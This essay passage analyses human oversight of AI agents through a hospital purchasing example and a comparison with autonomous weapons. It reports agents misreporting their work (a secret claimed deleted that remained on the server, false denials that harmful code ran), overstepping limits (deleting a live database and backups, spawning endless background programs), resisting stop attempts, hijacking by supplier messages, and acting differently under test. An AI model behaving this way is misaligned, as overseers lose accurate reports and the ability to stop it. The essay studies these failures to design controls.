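*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes more serious cases. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents fail. Each agent ran on its own virtual computer with access to email and a chat server. One researcher emailed an agent a secret and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it reset the email program on its own computer and reported that the secret was gone. But the message was still on the provider's server, where the agent's owner could read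 it. The agent had also lost its own access to email, which the owner had to set up again.

In another case, an agent asked to keep checking a file started two background programs that would run forever and announced "Setup Complete!" In a third case, an agent declared over a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who wrote because it could not block messages.

An agent can give a false report without meaning to deceive. The one with the secret had erased something, but not the copy that mattered. A supervisor who reads only the report makes the same mistake as the agent and has no way to notice it. Any later decision that relies on the report, by a person or another agent, is then based on false information. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure, did not measure how common they are, and used software at an early stage of development. *Characterizing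 LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) found that agents mentioned one type of security problem in their final reports in only 13 of the 62 trials in which it occurred, and three of those 13 reports falsely denied that harmful code had run.

The hospital can get much of its evidence from sources other than the agent. If the agent reports that it has cancelled an order, the head of purchasing can look for the supplier's confirmation. Bank records show what the hospital has paid, stockroom records show what has arrived, and the mail server keeps the emails as the agent sent them. Nobody keeps an independent record of why the agent chose one supplier over another, so the head of purchasing has to judge that from the offers the agent received.

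### Stopping safely

Someone who notices a problem may still be unable to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, which classifies 695 reported incidents with AI systems, counts 60 in which people could see the failure but had no real chance to prevent its effect. Another category contains 42 incidents in which an attempt to stop the system or hand control to a human failed. These counts include only incidents that became public, so they don't indicate how common such failures are.

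A coding agent on a routine task deleted a company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds. No supervisor could have reacted in time, so only a limit on the agent's access would have helped. At an Australian telecommunications company, an agent kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and stopping it did not bring back those already on the road. Summer Yue's messages to her email agent also failed to stop it.

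A stop command that the agent has to read and obey is therefore not enough. The hospital should be able to cancel the agent's credentials, block its payments at the bank and close its mailbox. It must also be able to stop everything the agent has started, including helpers, scheduled tasks and background programs like the two in the study by Shapira and colleagues. Another program needs to keep a list of these, since the agent may have lost track of them.

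**When work is half done**, an immediate stop can itself cause harm. Suppose the agent is changing glove suppliers and has cancelled the old contract, but the new supplier has not yet confirmed. If the head of purchasing stops the agent now, the hospital has no glove supplier. If the agent instead waits for confirmation before cancelling, a stop between the two steps leaves the hospital with two suppliers, which costs more but avoids a shortage. The head of purchasing can require this order in advance. For database changes, engineers often go further and group the changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, but software cannot do this with an email that a supplier has already read.

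The stop should therefore have two stages. The first immediately blocks new payments, orders and promises. In the second, a named person receives a list of open offers, unconfirmed orders and approaching deadlines, and decides what to complete and what to withdraw. Again, the list should come from the mail and purchasing systems.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* points out that people can undo an agent's action only if it leaves intact whatever they need to undo it. A backup that the agent can delete offers little protection. One agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and then could not restore the person's place. A hospital that wants to be able to cancel an order has to agree on a cancellation period with the supplier beforehand.

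The incidents also show that people often have no option between letting an agent continue and switching it off. If those are the only choices, the head of purchasing may hesitate to switch the agent off over one odd email. He would find it easier to block a single supplier or product, or to hold outgoing emails for an hour while the agent keeps comparing prices.

**When contact is lost**, nobody can give a stop command, so the system needs instructions in advance. Boardman and McNeish mention abort criteria and pre-programmed responses that people set before a mission. A munition with a radio link could, for instance, fly to an empty area and disarm itself if the link fails. But then an enemy could prevent the attack by jamming the radio, so a commander might prefer the munition to continue. She has to decide before the launch whether it would be worse to lose the attack or to be unable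 to stop it.

The hospital faces an easier choice. If its network fails, an agent on the manufacturer's servers could go on negotiating without anyone at the hospital knowing. The software that forwards the agent's orders could require a signal from the hospital every hour and hold new orders if none arrives. Deliveries that suppliers have already confirmed would continue. If the failure lasts for days, someone will have to buy gloves by telephone and will need to know what the agent had already ordered. The head of purchasing should rehearse both a network failure and an ordinary stop while the agent is doing real work, because testing a stop on an idle agent doesn't show that it will work on a busy one.

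### What nobody foresaw

Even though people perform poorly as reviewers, one argument against relying entirely on front-loaded control is that only somebody involved during the run can respond to an event nobody foresaw. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can write down every relevant consideration or list everything a flexible agent might do or get wrong. Thorough testing is too expensive for most organisations, and reviewing the results alone does not reliably reveal errors. The paper concludes that people have to assess an agent's actions while it is working.

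In the catheter case, someone who read the supplier's email before the agent replied could have thought of the clinic across town. A spending cap works without a reviewer, but it could not have shown that half was the better quantity. A person can also decide on the spot that the hospital's goal was too narrow. Advance instructions can authorise someone to broaden the goal, but they can't broaden it themselves for a case their author never imagined.

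Although the argument shows that someone should be able to intervene, the experiments with planted errors suggest that people who approve a long series of routine steps often won't notice when they need to. A second AI model might do better. But if that model decides what the hospital owes the clinic, the hospital has delegated this judgement as well, and if the model asks a human, that person still has to decide.

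People can also learn of unforeseen problems from sources other than the agent's log. The clinic might telephone the hospital, a nurse might complain about the gloves, or the head of purchasing might hear about the factory fire on the news. He can act on this information if outsiders know how to reach him and he can change or stop the run at once. Responding to such reports may be a better use of his time than approving 300 actions a day, although it doesn't help with harms that show up only in the agent's log.

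### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of systems that the act classifies as high-risk to design them so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

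The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

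These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed the act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. The earlier date is for uses that the act lists, such as recruitment and the triage of emergency patients, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. An agent that buys gloves is probably not high-risk, but one that decided which emergency patients to treat first would be. The act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, such as the munition.

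Whether advance specification can satisfy Article 14 depends partly on when a system counts as being in use. Baum and colleagues consider their approach "arguably in line with" the article. They treat the whole period after deployment as runtime and divide each run into phases of specification, action and inspection. On this view, a principal who writes instructions at the start of a run is already overseeing a system in use. This reading of the general requirement is plausible, especially since the article ties oversight measures to the system's autonomy.

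The more specific requirements are harder to meet with written instructions, which can't detect a malfunction their author did not anticipate and can't replace a stop button. Baum and colleagues don't propose removing live intervention either. If the hospital's agent were high-risk, Article 14 would probably not require the head of purchasing to approve all 300 actions. He might comply by reviewing five orders a day, if he could also detect anomalies among the other 295 actions and stop the agent safely. A system that nobody can reach after activation would be very hard to reconcile with the article, however carefully its principal had written the specification.

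## Where the comparison between weapons and AI agents holds and fails

Armies launch munitions that nobody can call back, and many lawyers and philosophers still count some of these weapons as under human control. If they are right, a principal might be able to control an AI agent through its specification and bounds alone. The argument has three premises:

1. People control some weapons even though nobody can intervene after launch.
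2. This is acceptable because people can anticipate and limit the weapon's effects beforehand.
3. People can anticipate and limit the effects of AI agents in the same way.

### Control after launch

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) argues that control doesn't require anyone to be able to step in. If it did, anti-tank mines, long-range artillery and self-guided missiles would all be wrong in principle, and Wood thinks they plainly aren't. He gives the example of a weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and ground vibration but can't distinguish them from bulldozers or heavy farm machines. Its user can keep it away from farmland, or launch it at night, when the farmers have gone home but the tanks are still out. On this view, control depends on humans setting the rules the weapon follows.

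Wood's idea of control is fairly undemanding. He holds that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still controls the gun, but does so criminally. He also holds that a thermostat is under its owner's control even if it cools the office on the day a colleague with a medical condition visits. The tracking condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would count against the thermostat, which can't respond to the colleague's illness. Wood replies that international law nowhere requires weapons to track reasons. His account makes it easy to accept that people control some weapons after launch, but it doesn't show that using them is acceptable, which depends on how well people can limit the effects.

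Critics object that considering a weapon's whole lifecycle lets control at the moment of use disappear. Article 36 originally called for control over "individual attacks", which Wood calls a ban in disguise because it would rule out even undisputed anti-missile systems. But if control can happen at any stage from government decisions to launch, an official can always point to someone who exercised some. A Hoover Institution essay that favours the lifecycle view concedes that control may be "nearly impossible" at the time of use. It adds that humans have the most control during political decisions and early research, when nobody knows where the weapon will be used. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* questions whether releasing a weapon from 4,000 miles away is meaningful control.

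Manufacturers' descriptions of loitering munitions provide some evidence for the critics' worry. Bode finds that most manufacturers say a human approves or supervises attacks, although many of the weapons appear able to strike without one. STM advertised its Kargu-2 as having both autonomous and manual modes. After a UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it to attack militias without human supervision, STM said that an operator fully performs the weapon's missions.

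Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, proposes as a minimum standard that human judgement must be a key part of the explanation of an outcome. She accepts that humans needn't decide at every step, but argues that judgement during development and testing can be too remote from a strike to explain it. She is discussing language-model agents that combine battlefield data or manage operations, and she doesn't object to every military use of agents.

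Defenders of the lifecycle view reply that the critics look for control in too few places. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* describes a strike that kills six noncombatants and argues that asking only about the operator's control overlooks the designers and the planner who authorized the weapon for that area. An essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, by one of the originators of meaningful human control, says the idea concerns processes and rules, not physical control over a weapon. Roff and Moyes (2016) do not specify how far away a person may be, in distance or time. Just Security accepts that vague assurances are not enough and says states must specify who exercises judgement, where and when. Bode, who is much more critical of current practice, also wants specific people across the lifecycle to have specific goals, such as acting as a fail-safe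 or protecting human dignity.

This reply seems right where somebody has filled in the names and decisions, which Davidovic's standard then helps to check. If we ask why the munition hit a particular radar, the answer is mostly that the commander chose radars, that area and those two hours. But it hit a radar beside a clinic because the crew moved and nobody could call the munition off. The commander controlled the kind of strike that would happen, but not each strike.

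### When a person is owed a judgement

If an army could show that its autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than its soldiers did, some people would consider it wrong to restrict the weapons, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes. Others see human control as a way to respect the victims and the gravity of the decision. Heyns (2017) takes the second position, arguing that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy in the use of force even if machines target better than people.

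On Heyns's view, an accurate forecast of a weapon's effects over a thousand strikes isn't enough, because each person killed was owed a human decision about that killing. A defender of the munition could answer that artillery crews don't consider each person in a target area either, and that the commander did decide on this launch. That answer is fairly good when the target is a radar, but weaker when the weapon picks out individual people, because the machine then makes the choice that Heyns wants a human to make.

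Most tasks for AI agents, such as choosing which gloves a hospital buys, don't involve a moral judgement that is owed to anyone. A task seems to call for one if it decides something serious about an identifiable person and the right answer depends on circumstances that the rules leave to discretion. Sentencing an offender, expelling a pupil and deciding whether someone is too ill to work all meet both conditions. Checking whether a pension applicant has turned 67 is serious for the applicant but requires no deliberation.

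An official with 40 files a day has 12 minutes for each and may not deliberate much. That is a reason to hire more officials or simplify the rules, but it doesn't show that officials owe nothing to the people in the files.

A task classified correctly at activation can need a different classification later in the run. The purchasing agent was restocking a hospital until day 17, when buying all 3,000 catheters meant that a clinic's patients might go without. The head of purchasing can add an escalation trigger for any purchase that would leave another provider's patients without treatment, but the trigger works only if the agent recognises such a purchase.

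### Why agents are harder to bound

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* reports the view that greater autonomy makes anticipating harm both more important and more difficult. Several differences between munitions and agents support this view.

**Agents interpret their goals.** The munition compares signals with a profile. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander tells an agent to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". The agent sets its own goals for surveillance, threat identification and interception, then reorders them when a new radar track appears. It may also treat a quiet area as dangerous if its memory includes a similar pattern that preceded an ambush, so situations that look identical to the operator can lead to different actions.

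This difference is a serious problem for the argument from weapons, because Wood's defence excludes weapons that learn in the field. He also thinks responsible use requires narrow limits on time and place. An agent that takes notes for 30 days and acts on them is close to what he excludes, even if its underlying model never changes.

**An AI agent's possible actions are open-ended.** Wood observes that a weapon carrying a single grenade can't bring down a multi-storey building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. An agent's email account has no comparable limit, because the effect of a message depends on who reads it. Enforced permissions can exclude many actions, but somebody has to think of those actions first.

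**Adversaries can send instructions to an agent.** A radar crew can use a decoy to make the munition hit the wrong object within the same 20 square kilometres. A message from a dishonest supplier can do more, because it may give the agent a different task. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) lists such hijacking among the risks of reduced human control. Bounds matter more here than the specification because the attacker is trying to replace the specification.

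**An agent can start other agents**, but a munition can't launch another munition. Sahoo describes how a group of agents could escape control even though each member responds sensibly. One compromised agent behaves oddly, so the agents around it become defensive and harder to correct. Their behavior then looks odd to still more agents, which become defensive too. Shared totals limit how much such a group can use, but they don't make it respond to correction again.

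**An agent has no fuel to run out.** The anti-personnel loitering munitions that Bode studied with Tom Watts can stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours, with a range of 5 to 50 kilometres. An agent keeps running for as long as somebody pays for the computing. This is the easiest difference to deal with, because an agent's credentials can expire, but a person has to decide to set that limit, whereas fuel limits a munition's flight automatically.

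### Why agents are often easier to control

**Contact with an AI agent is easy.** A commander may send a munition without a radio link because the enemy would jam the link or because the weapon acts too fast for anyone to use it. Neither reason applies to the head of purchasing, who can reach his agent by email. Weapons may show that advance control can be enough when live control is impossible, but they don't show that a principal may give up live control when it is this easy to keep. People are poor at reviewing long series of routine actions, so they may miss problems even when they can reach the agent, but contact still lets someone stop it when a nurse complains about the gloves.

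**People can undo many of an agent's acts.** The hospital can cancel an order within an agreed period, and it can keep a contract in draft until a human signs. The comparison with weapons makes such acts seem harder to reverse than they are, though it is about right for disclosures, which are hard to take back.

**Software can log everything an agent does.** The Hoover Institution's essay recommends the aerospace industry's practice after a crash, in which investigators establish whether the user or the equipment failed, then check the records to find who was responsible for the poor training or the faulty part. The hospital's investigators would have more evidence to work with than the commander's, because they would have every email and order, not just a crater, which may be all the commander's investigators have. Logs make inspection much easier if someone has time to read them.

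**Copies of an agent can be tested before use.** The hospital could run copies of its agent through 100 simulated months, with invented suppliers, epidemics and factory fires. An army can also run simulations, but a full test of the munition destroys it. However, Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* warns that an AI system may comply during testing and behave differently in use. A simulation must also last as long as the real run to reveal drift.

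Commanders also have a clearer legal standard for setting bounds than most principals of AI agents do. International humanitarian law specifies which effects a commander has to limit, and the same rules bind the enemy's commanders. Procurement law covers how the head of purchasing handles competing bids, but probably not how many catheters he should leave for the clinic across town. He could therefore enforce every bound perfectly and still permit something that many people would consider wrong. The legal standard is clearer for agents that file tax returns or keep accounts, but for most other tasks the principal has to supply much of the standard as well as the limits.

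People can anticipate and limit the effects of some agents, mostly those with narrow tasks and few ways to affect outsiders. They can do this only partly for an agent that negotiates with strangers for a month. Enforced caps limit its spending well, but its principal can't predict what it will tell people nearly as well as a tester can predict which signals a munition will attack.

### Measuring control during a mission

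Sahoo's *The Controllability Trap*, published in March 2026, draws a similar conclusion about military AI agents and proposes to measure human control while they work. It identifies six ways of losing control:

- the agent misreads an instruction
- it accepts a correction but carries on much as before
- it trusts its own evidence over the operator's judgement
- many small actions add up to something irreversible
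- the operator's picture of the agent goes out of date
- a group of agents stops responding.

Each of the six has a measure from 0 to 1, and the lowest is the overall "control quality score". The measure for corrections is based on how much the agent's behaviour changed, divided by how much the operator wanted it to change. Operators can check this measure during a mission by sending small, harmless commands that the agent can't distinguish from ordinary ones. If the overall score is above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they must go into a safe state, for example by returning to base. Software outside the agents is supposed to enforce these restrictions.

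Sahoo illustrates the proposal with eight drones watching a river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds them false sensor data, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells them to ignore the false target, but one drone moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The score drops to 0.58, which restricts all eight to reversible actions. The commander then resets the beliefs the drone formed from the false data, and by minute 45 the mission is back to normal.

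The mission is invented, and Sahoo reports no test of the framework and says that the measures still need calibration. The drone that carried out 40% of its order scores 0.67 for corrections, because Sahoo divides 0.4 by a target of 0.6. That score is too high for the measure alone to alert the commander. Elsewhere in the same example, Sahoo uses the ratio without dividing it by a target, which here would give 0.4. Whether ignoring most of an order counts as a minor or a serious loss of control therefore depends on a target that nobody has settled.

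An enemy could also deliberately lower the score to halt a mission. Sahoo calls this "denial of governance" and suggests keeping the exact thresholds secret and varying them.

The small test commands may be the most useful part of the framework for civilian agents, since they can be used without the rest of it. The head of purchasing could tell his agent not to contact a particular supplier for a day, then check the mail server. If the agent writes to the supplier anyway, he learns from a low-stakes test that he can't rely on it to follow his instructions.

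### Against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that some agents should not be built. They rank systems on five levels. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it decides how to use tools, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

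Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products, industry surveys and research, and asked how each level of autonomy affects values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits, including efficiency, grow with autonomy, but so do the risks to people. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. An agent that can write any code might override the limits that humans have set. They also describe a 1980 incident in which computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error.

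The paper reports that supporters of full autonomy hope it will help us understand human intelligence and make up for human error. Some also think artificial general intelligence would by its nature be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that humans should keep some control over such a system too.

A better reply is that the objection defines full autonomy in two ways. The text describes a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but the table of levels requires only that it write and run new code. By the table's definition, nobody should have built the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, because they wrote code for eleven days, even though a program checked their proof. By the text's definition, the objection applies only to agents that can get past their constraints,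 and a supporter of front-loaded control has every reason to agree with it. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) instead draws the line at systems that develop their own objectives without responsible human oversight. The purchasing agent stays below that line because the hospital sets its purposes.

It is also doubtful that more human control always reduces risk. A reviewer who approves everything adds little safety. In 1980, people had independent evidence and enough time to compare it, which is more than most reviewers of an agent's hundredth command have. The argument is persuasive that no agent should be able to change its own limits and that humans should keep the ability to say no, but it doesn't show that someone must approve each step.

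### Four test cases

**The purchasing agent** can work mostly under advance control, with a human available. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it, and when they wrote, technology companies were holding back from agents that buy things on their own. A separate account with a total cap deals with that danger. The head of purchasing should also review the largest orders and a random sample of the rest, and renew the run every week. During a shortage, the agent should send orders to a human, because the hospital's interests are then most likely to conflict with other people's. If the hospital can't spare anyone to answer the agent's questions, it should restrict the agent to reordering known products from known suppliers.

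A cyber-defence agent may have only milliseconds to stop malicious software from spreading through a hospital's network. Wood mentions defensive cyber systems among those that must act without human oversight to be effective. Nobody can approve an action that quickly, so control has to come from limits set in advance. The agent could be allowed to cut a computer off from the network for ten minutes, but not to delete anything, disconnect equipment that keeps patients alive, or attack machines outside the hospital, since a machine that appears to be attacking may belong to another victim.

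Suppose the agent responds to 2,000 alarms a day and is wrong about one in 1,000. It then disconnects two healthy computers a day for ten minutes each, which the hospital can tolerate. An attacker might set off false alarms to make the agent disconnect everything, so the agent also needs a limit, perhaps 20 computers at once. A human has to take over within the ten minutes, because the malware may start spreading again when the computer reconnects. Letting the agent act first and a human take over is defensible because a disconnection can be reversed. An air-defence crew faces similar time pressure, but it can't undo shooting down an airliner.

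**An agent out of contact for weeks** is the closest to the munition. Suppose one steers a survey vessel under sea ice for 42 days. Little happens there that would change the principal's mind. If a relevant change occurred once every 400 days on average, there would be a 10% chance that the authorization was stale by the end. At the rate in the earlier hospital example, one change every 20 days, the chance would be 88%.

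Advance control alone is defensible here if the vessel could harm very few people and has a safe way to end its mission. The principal also needs to decide beforehand which irreversible acts to allow. Otherwise, Sahoo's rule that an agent may take only reversible actions after a missed checkpoint would apply for nearly the whole voyage, so the agent could not drop a sensor on the seabed. The principal should not let an agent buy supplies or negotiate with people for weeks without contact. If an agent is out of contact only because nobody wanted to pay for a connection, the principal should pay for one or shorten the run.

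**An agent that decides people's benefit claims** should not be able to refuse a claim that depends on judgement. Someone who says they are too ill to work is owed a decision by a person who has considered their circumstances. The agent could approve claims that meet a clear rule, such as one based on age and residence, while a human checks a sample. If an approval turns out to be wrong, the benefits office should not demand the money back from someone who answered its questions honestly.

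The strongest objection is that caseworkers make mistakes too. Suppose they wrongly refuse 5 in 100 valid claims and the agent would wrongly refuse only 2. Among 10,000 people with valid claims, caseworkers would wrongly refuse 300 more than the agent would. That is a lot of harm to accept so that a human hears each claim, and many of those 300 people would probably prefer the agent.

The office can reduce wrong refusals without delegating refusals to the agent. A caseworker decides first, and if the caseworker refuses a claim that the agent would approve, a second caseworker considers it afresh. If the errors of the agent and both caseworkers were independent, only about 35 of the 10,000 would be wrongly refused, instead of 500. The true number would be higher, since a claim that is difficult for one of them is probably difficult for all.

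The order matters because, Wood warns, people who see a machine's recommendation first tend to defer to it and are then no longer making the choice themselves. The caseworkers also need the original medical letters. Davidovic compares someone who relies on data that an agent has selected to a prosecutor whom the police haven't told about an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the police's omission explains why it was brought. Similarly, a caseworker could listen carefully to the claimant and still refuse the claim because the agent's summary left out a specialist's letter.
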